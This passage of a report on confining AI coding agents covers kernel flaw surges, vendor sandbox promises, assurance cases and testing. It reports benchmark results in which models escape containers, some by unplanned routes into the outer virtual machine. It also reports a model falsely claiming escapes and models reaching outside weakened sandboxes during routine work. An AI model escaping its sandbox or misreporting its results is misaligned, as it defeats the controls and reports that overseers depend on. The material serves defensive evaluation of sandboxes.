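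Anderson saw some ways around this problem. The simplest is that perhaps only 1% of flaws matter for security, so his attacker would need 100 helpers. That defence is weak now that an attacker can rent AI to do the helpers' work. One repair may also remove a whole class of flaws. Provos recommends processors that tag each piece of memory, so that many memory errors stop a program instead of letting an attacker take it over. Some phones already have such processors. The last option is to make the part that matters for security small enough for defenders to find all its flaws. Amazon's engineers moved in that direction with Firecracker, and a strict system call filter does this to some extent for a shared kernel.

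### The Linux kernel in 2026

Four serious Linux flaws, named Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, Fragnesia and DirtyDecrypt, became public within about two weeks in 2026. They were in different parts of the kernel, but each let a program gain root privileges by tampering with the kernel's cached copies of files it had no right to change. Sean Rickerd of Red Hat writes that researchers found a weakness in one place, looked for the same mistake in neighbouring code and increasingly found it there. In 2010, Clark and colleagues suggested that this might be one reason why later flaws are found faster than the first.

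Rickerd doesn't say how the researchers found these four, but AI accounts for much of the wider increase. Willison quotes Tarreau as saying that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, ten a week in 2025, and five to ten a day by early 2026.

In August Greg Kroah-Hartman published a graph of the number of catalogued security flaws developers fix in each Linux release. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a Russian news report, gives an average of about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 for version 7.2. Kroah-Hartman hinted at the cause, remarking that some tools had recently become a bit better at finding bugs. Maintainers called themselves "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

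The graph counts flaws that developers fixed. These may have been in the kernel for years, so the graph doesn't show that new versions are worse. Kernel developers also use broad criteria for listing flaws. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) explains that a fix for any weakness affecting confidentiality, integrity or availability can get an entry. Many of these flaws wouldn't help an agent escape a sandbox.

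OpenAI's search is more informative because the company checked what an attacker could do with each flaw. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that the search found 1,724 flaws and produced 948 root exploits and 291 exploits that could leak information. The exploits worked on typical versions of Linux with the usual protections turned on. Contests such as Pwn2Own pay $20,000 to $70,000 for one such root exploit, at least 15 times what each one cost OpenAI.

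OpenAI's agents had first picked out the 2.8 million lines of code that looked most likely to have flaws, about 7% of the kernel. If the same search found flaws at the same density in the other 93%, the total would be nearly 25,000. That is probably too high, because the agents had picked the most suspicious code, but a better model could find more in the same 7%. The search gives little reason to think that Linux is close to running out of flaws.

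In the same work, OpenAI tried its exploits in the hardened setup that Google uses for its kernel contest, which exposes less of the kernel. There, 21 exploits gained root privileges and 25 leaked information. If OpenAI tried all 948 root exploits, the reduced attack surface stopped about 98% of them. Few other measurements show so clearly how much a filter can help a shared-kernel sandbox. But 21 is a lot for one search, since contestants had demonstrated only 26 such exploits in all of 2026. A coding agent's sandbox may also have to leave more of the kernel open than Google's contest does.

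Adapting a published exploit to work on a container has also become cheap. McCune's experiment in *Do containers still contain?*, on a flaw called CIFSwitch, took a single request to a model, two hours and $13. He writes that he didn't know C well enough to do the work himself, and that in earlier years he would have waited to see whether somebody else managed it. This was one attempt on one flaw, so it doesn't show how often a model would fail, but at that price an attacker can afford many failures.

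At Red Hat, Rickerd tested the published Fragnesia exploit in containers with less and less protection. It failed almost immediately under OpenShift's normal settings, and again in a container where the program ran as root. He then removed nearly every restriction, including the system call filter. The exploit got further, but SELinux still blocked a step it needed.

However, Rickerd used the exploit that other people had written, while McCune's model kept changing its exploit until it worked in the new setting. An attacker facing OpenShift could also adapt the exploit, or choose a flaw that doesn't depend on the blocked step. The test is good evidence that layers stop ready-made attacks and delay attackers. Measuring that delay would require giving a capable model the same vulnerable kernel and letting it look for a way past SELinux.

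### Fixes that come faster than owners install them

In Anderson's model, the defender benefits as soon as they find a flaw, but in practice a system's owner benefits only after installing the fix. Until then, the published fix can help an attacker. Faster discovery therefore leaves owners who are slow to install fixes worse off.

Linux releases come out about every ten weeks, so the old rate of 500 fixes per release is about seven a day, and the current 1,500 is about 21 a day. A machine 30 days behind would have lacked about 210 security fixes at the old rate and would lack about 640 now. Most of these fixes concern hardware the machine doesn't have or flaws that nobody can exploit, but to get back to 210, its owner would still have to cut the delay to ten days. Canonical's move to a two-week update cycle helps, although it shortens only the time before a fix is available, not the time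 before somebody restarts the machine.

In July 2026 the kernel's developers published 432 catalogue entries in two days. SC Media quotes Jan Schaumann, chief information security architect at the internet company Akamai, who thinks reviewing and patching each flaw individually is becoming impractical. He suggests that owners either deal with critical flaws as they appear or update all their machines every week. He admits that large organisations would struggle to do this, because their testing procedures are long and their contracts limit when they can change a system.

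Nobody seems to have published a good late-2026 measurement of how long owners of agent sandboxes take to install kernel fixes. The known cases, such as the packet-filter flaw that Edera examined and the outdated library in the Trail of Bits test, aren't encouraging.

Vendors can be slow too. Clark and colleagues found that about a fifth of the first flaws in new releases had already been disclosed in an earlier version, so those releases were vulnerable from their first day. A company that bundles bubblewrap, a proxy and several libraries into an agent product can make the same mistake with any of them.

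A developer with one laptop can install updates sooner, because no contracts delay them and the developer can restart the machine the same day. The developer loses this advantage if the agent runs inside a virtual machine or container image that was set up months ago and is never updated.

### Telling a temporary surge from a lasting one

By November some people thought the flood of kernel patches might have peaked. A fall in reports would be weak evidence that the flaws are running out, because researchers may have moved on to other software, or maintainers may have stopped accepting some kinds of report. Alexopoulos and colleagues note that earlier declines in discovery may also have happened because people search less once the easy successes are over.

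The average age of the flaws that developers fix would be a better guide. If AI tools are clearing out a backlog, that age should rise for a while and then fall sharply, because the tools will catch new mistakes within weeks. Fuzzing did not produce this pattern in Linux. If developers in 2028 are still fixing flaws from 2015 as often as they do now, the backlog is much larger than the optimists hoped.

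AI also lets a company measure how many flaws a given amount of searching finds. Ozment and Schechter couldn't do this because they didn't know how much effort lay behind each report, but a company that searches with a model knows exactly what it spent. Once developers have fixed everything from the first search, OpenAI could spend another $1.2 million searching the same 2.8 million lines with the same models. If the second search found 50 flaws instead of 1,724, those models would have nearly run out of flaws to find in that code. Repeating the search with a stronger model would then show whether the remaining flaws were few or only harder to find. The surge is temporary only if both searches find few flaws. If every new generation of models finds another thousand, owners will face repeated surges, which for them would be much the same as one that never ends.

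The overlap between independent searches is another useful sign. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. If all flaws were equally easy to find, other people would have found about a third of everything such tools can find in that code. The real share is probably lower, because different searches tend to find the same easy flaws. Even so, it is far above the 1% in Anderson's example, and if it rose towards 90%, that would be strong evidence that one generation of tools had little left to find.

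Heavy scrutiny won't use up the flaws if new code adds them as fast as they are fixed. Shi and colleagues found no clear improvement in the code recent developers write, and Mozilla worries that AI-written code will be harder to understand. Developers can catch more mistakes by running the search tools before they publish a change. Researchers could test whether that works by counting how many of the flaws in each release are less than a year old.

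For Linux, the evidence available in late 2026 favours planning for a lasting surge. One search of a small part of the kernel found more flaws than developers fixed in a whole release. The earlier studies suggest that improvement will take years, not months, and stronger models keep arriving. Small, heavily searched components such as Firecracker could reach the far end of Anderson's curve, where new flaws are rare, much sooner. If an owner plans for a lasting surge that doesn't happen, the only loss is some effort spent on strict filters, fast updates and perhaps a separate kernel for the riskiest agents. Waiting for the flaws to run out may leave the sandbox exposed while attackers are finding them fastest.

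## What a sandbox's documentation should state

Installing updates quickly protects an owner against escapes only if the maintainers consider them flaws and fix them. Administrators who confined servers with chroot learned in 2007 that Linux's developers did not consider escapes from it flaws, because nobody had promised that chroot would stop a determined program. So an owner should first check what the maintainers say a mechanism is for and which bug reports they would reject.

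### What the maintainers promise

QEMU's *Security* divides uses of the virtual machine program in two. If the guest runs through an accelerator such as KVM, on one of the listed machine types, the developers assume that it may be malicious and treat an escape as a security bug. If QEMU emulates the processor in software, they don't, and users "must not rely on QEMU to provide guest isolation". Much of the emulation code is old, and its developers didn't write it with hostile guests in mind. The documentation for version 4.1, from 2019, already made this distinction. A developer who runs Intel software in a virtual machine on a recent Mac may not notice the difference, because the machine looks much the same from inside, but QEMU has to emulate the Intel processor, so the developer gets no security promise.

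In 2026 QEMU's developers also listed problems that they treat as ordinary bugs even in the supported use. Berrangé proposed the list in July, in the patch *docs*, so that incoming reports would be handled consistently. If the guest's administrator crashes QEMU, the developers consider the damage self-inflicted. They also usually treat bugs that make QEMU use unlimited memory as ordinary, and expect the host's owner to prepare for them. Michael Tsirkin replied on the mailing list that unlimited memory use "really is a bug we need to fix". He wrote that when his own computer ran short of memory, Linux seemed to kill Firefox about half the time. The current documentation still treats these memory bugs as ordinary. An owner who gives an agent administrator rights inside a QEMU virtual machine should therefore set a memory limit outside it.

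containerd is the program that Docker and Kubernetes use to fetch images and manage containers. In their threat model, containerd's developers promise that a container gets no more privilege than its configuration requests. They also take responsibility for hostile content in images. For example, they fixed a 2026 flaw in which a label inside an image could lead containerd to run a program on the host with root's rights. But they exclude escapes through runc or the kernel, and refer those reports to the projects concerned. Anyone who runs untrusted programs is supposed to add a stronger sandbox, such as gVisor, at a higher level.

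Bubblewrap's developers promise even less, describing it in *SECURITY.md* as a toolkit and "not a complete, ready-made sandbox". Some callers use it only to rearrange the files a program sees, with no security purpose. How well it protects the host depends entirely on the arguments it receives, and the program that supplies them has to define its own security model.

Apple's manual marks sandbox-exec as deprecated, but Apple uses the underlying Seatbelt machinery to confine its own system services and requires Mac App Store apps to use a sandbox built on it. Apple's security updates also regularly fix flaws that let an app escape the sandbox, so the kernel's enforcement looks well maintained. However, Apple hasn't promised to keep the command, or to keep profiles written by other companies working in future versions of macOS. A vendor that depends on sandbox-exec should say what it would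 do if Apple removed the command.

Containerd's developers leave defending against hostile programs to whoever deploys the containers, and bubblewrap's developers leave the security model to whoever writes the calling program. A coding agent's vendor often fills both roles. If the vendor makes no promise about the whole sandbox either, the user is in much the same position as the administrators who relied on chroot.

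### What the vendors of coding agents promise

OpenAI tells Codex users that they "aren't just trusting the agent's intentions" but also trusting that it works within enforced limits. How much trust the agent deserves depends on those limits. The table compares the defaults and stated limits in Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June, and Cursor's *Run Modes* as of November.

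| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes, in the recommended mode |
| Network for commands | Each new host needs approval | Off | Nearly 100 built-in domains, plus the user's own |
| Project files that commands can't change | Agent settings, Git hooks and configuration, editor settings, shell startup files | All Git data, agent settings | Git hooks and configuration, editor settings, agent settings |
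| Running a command outside | A person or a second model approves, depending on the mode; some settings need no approval | A person approves, or a reviewing agent if the user chooses | A second model reviews the command |
| A limit the vendor states | The sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary" | A check on host names reduces one kind of attack but doesn't eliminate it | The reviewing model can make mistakes |

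The network defaults differ most. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can open a route for data to leave, and Cursor's built-in list includes github.com. This saves users many prompts, and a developer who needs GitHub would approve it anyway, but somebody who switches products and expects the same protection won't get it. Cursor's default also lets the agent read files outside the project without approval, though an option added in October requires it.

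All three vendors mention prompt injection, but none describes the assumed attacker as clearly as Zed does. Zed's developers designed their sandbox to withstand a motivated attacker who controls every file in the project and runs as an ordinary user. They explicitly don't assume a well-meaning but sometimes careless agent. They also say that, on Windows, they can't guarantee this protection for projects stored on the Windows drive. Protection there depends on behaviour that they tested and couldn't exploit, but they found no documentation that it holds in every version and configuration.

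Vendors also change their promises. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that even if an attacker took control of Claude Code through prompt injection, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". Further down, the same page described ways data might still get out. By October, Anthropic had removed that sentence and was advising readers to review the limitations before relying on the sandbox. Cursor, by contrast, removed a caveat. In July, its documentation had the heading "Auto-review is not a security boundary", about the second model that approves commands. The November version keeps the warning about mistakes but not the heading. A developer who relies on a page like this should save a dated copy.

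### Three requirements from 1972

The US Air Force had a related problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. In a 1972 report for the Air Force, the consultant James P. Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. He required that programs be unable to avoid the monitor or tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. His requirements are still a good way to examine a sandbox because they apply to the whole arrangement, not just the mechanism.

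A coding agent's sandbox can meet the first requirement for shell commands, because the kernel checks their requests regardless of what the model decided to run. The sandbox usually doesn't meet that requirement for the rest of the agent, such as Claude Code's file tools and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work. Even a boundary around the whole agent doesn't cover trust handoffs.

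The second requirement is harder to meet for the policy than for the kernel. Vendors protect the agent's settings from the commands it runs, but part of the policy can come with the project, which a stranger may have written. In Cursor, a project's sandbox file takes priority over the user's own, though not over a team's policy. In Claude Code, a project's settings can switch on options that weaken the sandbox unless the user or an administrator has locked it.

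Potiuk (2026), in *RFC-AI-0002*, discusses a similar mistake in a setup for Apache Software Foundation projects that use agents on unpublished security reports. One tool asks the calling program to identify itself and sets permissions based on the answer. Potiuk warns that this stops only honest callers, because an agent can give a false name. So he split the tool into two commands. The one that runs without approval can't change anything, whatever name or settings it receives.

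Shared-kernel sandboxes fail the third requirement, since nobody can completely analyse tens of millions of lines of Linux. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, from a company that runs its own agents in microVMs, argues that a microVM's monitor is small enough to audit, at tens of thousands of lines. The smaller size is an advantage, but Firecracker also relies on KVM, so it comes closer to Anderson's standard without meeting it. In 2009 researchers completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, a small kernel, but ordinary laptops don't run on it, so for now their owners need a reason for confidence other than complete verification.

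### An assurance case for one laptop

An assurance case is a written argument that links a security claim to the evidence for it and states its assumptions. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim in an assurance case can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it needs. The paper uses "sandbox" more broadly than this report does, for any controlled environment in which people test an AI system, including robots. In one of its examples, a complete record of the forces on a robot's gripper can't support a claim about safe contact if the calibration file is missing. Likewise, a hundred good tests of a sandbox's file rules can't make up for an untested network filter.

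Suppose a developer uses Claude Code on an Ubuntu laptop to work on JavaScript projects written by strangers. The developer has turned the sandbox on and locked the settings. Claude Code quits if the sandbox can't start, never retries a command outside it, and blocks connections to any host that isn't on the allowed list. A short assurance case might read as follows.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
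| Claim | No shell command that the agent runs can change files outside the project and a temporary folder, read the rest of the home folder apart from the exceptions Anthropic lists, or connect to any host except the npm package registry. |
| Assumed attacker | Someone who wrote every file in the project and everything else the agent reads, and so may choose every command it runs. The attacker has an ordinary user's rights and knows all published flaws. |
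| Exclusions | Zero-days in the kernel, bubblewrap or the proxy; damage inside the project; what the registry does with data it receives; connections disguised as traffic to the registry; the agent's own file and web tools, hooks and helper programs; text that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. |
| Versions | Claude Code 2.1.285, Ubuntu 24.04, and the exact kernel and bubblewrap packages installed on a stated date. |
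| Evidence | Anthropic's documentation for this version; a saved copy of the settings in force; the developer's own attempts to break each rule, all of which failed; the record of installed updates. Missing: an independent review of the proxy. |
| Events that void the case | A new version of any listed component; a kernel more than seven days behind on security fixes; a new permitted host, folder or unsandboxed command; a published escape that affects these versions; a new editor extension that runs project files. |

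The network part of this claim is the weakest. It rests on Anthropic's description and a few attempts by one developer, and Claude Code's network filter has had at least two flaws. The file rules can't make up for this, because each kind of restriction depends on the other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that an agent with open network access can send out private keys, and an agent that can change any file can escape and get network access. Under Singh and colleagues' rule, the developer should either claim less or get better evidence about the proxy.

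Excluding zero-days is a large concession after a year in which one search found 948 ways to gain greater privileges in Linux. Documenting the exclusion at least makes it a deliberate choice. A developer who can't accept it needs a separate kernel and a new case based on that kernel.

The claim also covers only what commands do while they run. For what happens afterwards, Cohen and colleagues list seven questions that buyers should put to vendors. For this laptop, the answers might be:

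| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What can the agent write? | Most of the project, including its source code and build scripts. |
| Which programs outside the sandbox trust those files? | The editor and its extensions, build tools that the developer runs in an ordinary terminal, and any server that builds the project later. |
| Which background services can it reach? | Sandboxed commands can't reach those that use Unix domain sockets, provided the optional seccomp filter is installed. |
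| Which commands skip approval, and why? | Nearly all sandboxed commands, if the developer chooses that mode, because the sandbox limits what they can do. |
| Does the policy apply to command names, paths or actual effects? | The kernel checks file paths and the proxy checks host names. Approval rules look at the text of a command. |
| Can the product tell the agent's files from the user's? | The sandbox documentation doesn't describe a way. Git shows what changed, but not who changed it. |
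| What gets recorded when a trusted program runs something the agent wrote? | The sandbox documentation describes no such record. |

The last two answers are the least satisfactory. Pillar sells a product that keeps such records, but the questions are still fair. Without a record, the developer has to rely on reviewing the agent's changes. Zed also recommends turning off editor helpers that automatically run code from the project.

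### Documents that nobody reads, and documents that are wrong

One objection to documenting a sandbox's limits is that few developers will read the documentation. In a forum thread titled *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, a user complained about Cursor's default settings. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, pointed out that the user had opened the whole disk as a project. The sandbox confines an agent to the project, so this agent could access the whole disk. Cursor's documentation describes this limit accurately, but that didn't help the user.

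Vendors can reduce this problem by building a stated limit into the software. QEMU's developers have started to mark which components they consider a security boundary, and an owner can configure QEMU to reject all others, so the owner doesn't have to remember the list. But QEMU still accepts every component by default. Claude Code's setting to quit when the sandbox can't start is also off by default. The people least likely to read the documentation are also the least likely to find these settings, so better defaults would help them more than clearer documentation.

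Thorough documentation can also be wrong. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that sandboxed commands couldn't contact any domain the user hadn't allowed, but a flaw in the network filter that became public the same month made this false for anyone with an affected version. Cursor's statements have also been hard to reconcile. In May, Cursor documented that commands on the user's approved list skip the sandbox's restrictions. But in another forum thread, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, someone who appears to be on Cursor's staff confirmed that the list has no effect in sandbox mode and admitted that the interface is confusing. The two statements may describe different versions, but a user would have trouble telling which one applied.

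An independent reviewer can check whether the software does what its documentation says and whether the documented exclusions are reasonable. Tsirkin questioned one such exclusion in a public exchange when he objected to QEMU's rule on memory. A vendor's staff may have the same arguments in private, so customers never learn which limits were controversial. A reviewer paid by the vendor may face limits on what to examine or publish, so a review should state its scope and who paid for it.

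Reviews also go out of date. Anthropic's October page mentions changes to sandbox behaviour in more than a dozen versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.186 to 2.1.285. A review of one version is weak evidence about the proxy or the settings several months later. The review would be more useful if the vendor listed which parts of the sandbox had changed since, so that the reviewer could check only those.

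### What official rules require

Official guidance on AI doesn't yet call for a document like the one above. Singh and colleagues relate their framework to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and to NIST's programme on testing and evaluating AI. Both encourage developers to measure risks and record the results, but neither specifies what a vendor must state about a coding agent's sandbox. The EU's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", but these are programmes in which companies develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision, and taking part in one doesn't show that a product can confine anything.

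The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer because it covers most software sold in the EU, not only AI. Under the timetable lawmakers adopted in 2024, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, they must also tell users what a product is for, what security properties it has, and which foreseeable uses could create serious risks. For a coding agent, this information could reasonably include which programs trust the agent's files. The act doesn't require a vendor to name the attacker a sandbox is meant to stop, so customers will have to ask.

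## What testing can show about a sandbox

If a customer asks a vendor which attackers its sandbox can stop, the vendor will probably describe its tests. These range from a script that reads the settings to a mathematical proof, and they support very different claims. A successful test attack proves that the sandbox can fail. If the attack fails, the sandbox may be strong, or the attacker may have been unlucky, unskilled or looking in the wrong place.

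### Checks on the configuration

The simplest test checks whether the documented protections are switched on. A script can start a sandbox, try to read a forbidden file or open a forbidden connection, and report the result within seconds. One attempted connection would have revealed the open route to the internet in Anthropic's security exercises.

A check can mislead if it covers only part of a sandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, examined arrakis, a microVM product whose hypervisor runs as 33 threads, or parallel strands of one program. The main thread has no system call filter, but the other 32, which handle the guest's requests, all have one. A script that inspected only the main thread would wrongly report that the filter was missing.

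A configuration check is worth running first, because capable AI models exploit the mistakes it catches almost every time. It can't find flaws in the protections themselves.

### SandboxEscapeBench

The best evidence for that comes from SandboxEscapeBench, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford built to measure how well models can break out of containers. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, which introduced it in March 2026, describes the design as a sandbox within a sandbox. The model works in a container that runs inside a hardened virtual machine. A file in the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a secret phrase. The model gets a command line, usually with administrator rights inside the container, and instructions to escape and find the phrase. If it succeeds, it is still confined to the virtual machine, away from AISI's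 real systems.

A program compares the model's answer with the phrase, so a model can't pass just by claiming to have escaped. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the first round, falsely claimed this in 87% of the failures the researchers examined.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 public tasks. Four involve the software that manages containers across machines, eight involve the software that sets up and runs each container, and six involve the kernel. An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, from under ten minutes to one or two hours. Two more experts rated the tasks independently, and no two ratings of the same task differed by more than two levels.

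Each model attempted each task five times. The first nine models could use 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the later ones could use 100 million. The table gives the share of successful attempts for eight of the models.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
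| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

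The first two levels consist mostly of configuration mistakes, such as a container with far too many privileges. The stronger models escaped at these levels almost every time. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, so the public benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better model.

The table exaggerates how much the models themselves improved, because the later ones had forty times as many tokens and success rose with the number of tokens. Marchand and colleagues write that the first models, including Opus 4.5, never succeeded at levels 4 and 5, but their full results list two successes for Opus 4.5 at level 5. It may have succeeded by an easier route, like the one it found through the same task during development.

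The difficulty ratings are a better guide to how hard tasks are for people than for models. All four later models did better at level 5 than at level 4, and three of them never solved a level 4 task. Both level 4 tasks involve the software that manages containers across machines, while most level 5 tasks involve kernel flaws. An owner can't assume a model will fail at an attack just because a human expert would find it hard.

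None of the benchmark's published results shows a model using a zero-day. Marchand and colleagues built every task around a documented weakness to keep the measurement controlled. AISI reports that every escape by the first models used a previously disclosed flaw, and the paper mentions no new flaw for the later ones. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model would escape from an up-to-date, well-configured container, because it contains no such task. The Trail of Bits test, in which a model found zero-days in QEMU, is better evidence of whether a model could do this, but it covers only one computer.

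A low score may also reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failures, often after requesting proof that it had permission, and it scored far below the older GPT-5. An attacker could choose a model that continues without such proof.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended with an unresponsive sandbox, typically because the agent's attack had crashed something. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because in real use a crash would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable for measuring escapes, but the score leaves out the damage a crash can do.

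The models also found four routes that the designers hadn't planned. Two used default login details to get into the outer virtual machine, and two used easier kernel flaws than the intended ones. The researchers discovered these routes by reading the records of successful attempts, and then closed them. If AISI had only counted phrases without reading the records, it would have credited the models with skills they hadn't shown. Singh and colleagues warn more generally that a system under test can corrupt the evidence about itself.

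Siren, a test from Anthropic, measures how willing models are to leave a weakened sandbox during routine work. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as telling the model the sandbox's rules and giving it a way to report weaknesses, reduced by up to 96% how often models reached outside. Anthropic also used Siren to tune a separate safeguard that checks agents' actions before they run, and it now tests new models with Siren before release. The results are useful for dealing with an overeager agent but less useful against prompt injection, because an outsider who has taken over an agent can tell it to ignore the rules.

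### A comparison of Docker, gVisor and Firecracker

Andronchik and Lokhmakov studied sandboxes without using a model to attack them. In May 2026 they compared five products by measuring what each exposed on the same server and reading each product's public records. Three of the products rely on mechanisms that now confine many agents. Daytona uses Docker containers, e2b uses Firecracker, and gVisor is itself one of these mechanisms.

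| Measurement | Docker, in Daytona | gVisor | Firecracker, in e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls that the filter on the host allows | No filter | 84 | 55 |
| Different system calls seen during a data-analysis job | 62 | 41 | 13 |
| Risky kernel features within reach, out of 14 | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Details of the host leaked, out of 28 checks | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Public flaws in two years | 4, all escapes | 3, no escapes | 2, both possible escapes |
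| Public fuzzing | Two narrow targets | Continuous | None |
| Engine version in the product | Current | Current | Unchanged for 399 days |

The Docker column reflects Daytona's choices more than Docker's. Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default system call filter and several other protections. The filter is loose, allowing 361 system calls unconditionally, but an ordinary Docker container keeps it and the other protections, so it is more secure than this column suggests.

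The fourteen risky features include io_uring and user namespaces, which attackers have often used. Access to these features is also hard to compare across products, because a program in a microVM may reach only its guest's kernel through them, while a program in a container reaches the host's. Andronchik and Lokhmakov point out that a program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it.

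They refuse to combine the measurements into one score because owners care about different things. gVisor was the only product they approved without reservations on resistance to escapes alone. That verdict depends on very few flaws. Their rule requires no public escape flaws in the past two years, and both of Firecracker's appeared in 2026. Firecracker would have passed at the end of 2025 with nearly the same code.

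This study involved no actual attacks. It assumes one owner running hostile code on their own servers, and leaves out attacks between customers and processor attacks such as Spectre, so a cloud company can't use it to judge whether its customers are safe from each other. It is more useful for finding poor maintenance. The makers of e2b had kept the same default version of Firecracker for over a year, and that version lacked a fix for a serious flaw that Amazon had repaired at least 44 days earlier. A customer who chose e2b for Firecracker's design would have missed this unless they also checked the version.

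### What fuzzing has missed

The row on fuzzing matters because a fuzzer's strange inputs can expose flaws nobody has thought of, but only if the fuzzer runs. Cloud Hypervisor, the engine inside arrakis, comes with 18 fuzzing programs, including one for its virtual disk. The project's automated checks compiled these programs but never ran them. In May 2026 the project's developers fixed a flaw in the virtual disk that might have let a guest take over the host. A security auditor from another project, Qubes OS, had found the flaw by hand.

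By contrast, libkrun, the engine of the product microsandbox, has no public fuzzer and no published flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call it "structurally unmeasured" and decline to rank its record. Vendors may also fuzz in private. Amazon probably does so for Firecracker, but customers can't see the results.

When a fuzzer does run for a long time, its owner can estimate how much it has missed. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will produce a new behaviour is

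*f* ÷ *n*

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f* is the number of behaviours that the fuzzer has seen exactly once.

Given all the others, one of the *n* inputs would have been a surprise only if no other input had produced the same behaviour. There are *f* such inputs, so a fraction *f*/*n* of the *n* inputs would have been surprises, and the next input should have about the same chance of being one.

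Suppose a fuzzer has tried 10 million inputs and seen 200 behaviours exactly once each. The chance that the next input reveals a new behaviour is 200 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 50,000. At 1,000 inputs a second, a new behaviour would appear about every 50 seconds, so the owner should keep testing. If, after a billion inputs, the fuzzer has seen only two behaviours exactly once, the chance falls to 1 in 500 million, or roughly one new behaviour every six days at the same speed.

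If triggering an undiscovered flaw always counts as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input triggers one is no greater than this estimate. But fuzzers usually define a behaviour by which parts of the code ran, and a flaw can go undetected in code that has run thousands of times without the particular value that breaks it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a 2025 improvement to the main Linux fuzzer that reached only about 5–7% more of the code's branches but caused more than twice as many crashes. The estimate also assumes that the fuzzer picks each input independently, but modern fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose new ones.

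### What 300 failed attempts establish

A similar calculation applies to attacks by models. Suppose an owner has a model attack a sandbox 300 times, each time from a fresh start, and it never escapes. If the chance of escape on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is about 4.9%, and for any higher *p* it is lower, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the escape rate. When the number of attempts is large, this bound is approximately three divided by the number of attempts.

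The bound still allows 100 escapes in 10,000 sessions.

| Attempts without an escape | 95% upper bound per attempt | Escapes this allows in 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The first row applies to SandboxEscapeBench, where a 0% score on a single task means the model failed all five attempts. That result would not be surprising even if the model could succeed a third of the time.

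Many of the early attempts in that benchmark cost about $1 each. At that price, 30,000 attempts would cost $30,000, which a large vendor could easily afford. If costs rose in proportion to the token limit, 30,000 attempts at the later models' higher limit could cost over $1 million.

These figures are calculated as if every session were an attack, so they overstate the risk in ordinary coding, where most agents aren't trying to escape. They understate the risk when an outsider has hijacked the agent.

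### Attackers who adapt

Both calculations assume that future attempts will resemble past ones, but an attacker has no reason to stick to the kinds of attempts already made. Suppose a flaw appears only when an eight-byte field holds one particular value. A simple fuzzer that guesses at random has about one chance in 18 quintillion of finding it with each input, and at 1,000 inputs a second it would need hundreds of millions of years. An attacker who reads the source code can supply the value on the first try. The Good–Turing estimate was correct about the fuzzer's next input, but it doesn't apply to the attacker's, which isn't drawn from the same distribution.

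The bound on 300 attempts fails in the same way. Marchand and colleagues warn that a model that fails with a given number of tokens may succeed with more. When they gave two models a hint about each container's weakness, Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks roughly doubled. An attacker can get such hints from a published fix. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite an experiment in which attackers improved a hacking agent's success on a standard test by more than 40% with at most $36 of computing.

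Escapes also aren't independent. If 10,000 sessions run on the same kernel, an attacker who finds one working escape can reuse it in all of them. Even with a 1% bound, an owner might see no escapes for months and then thousands in a day, rather than up to 100 scattered ones.

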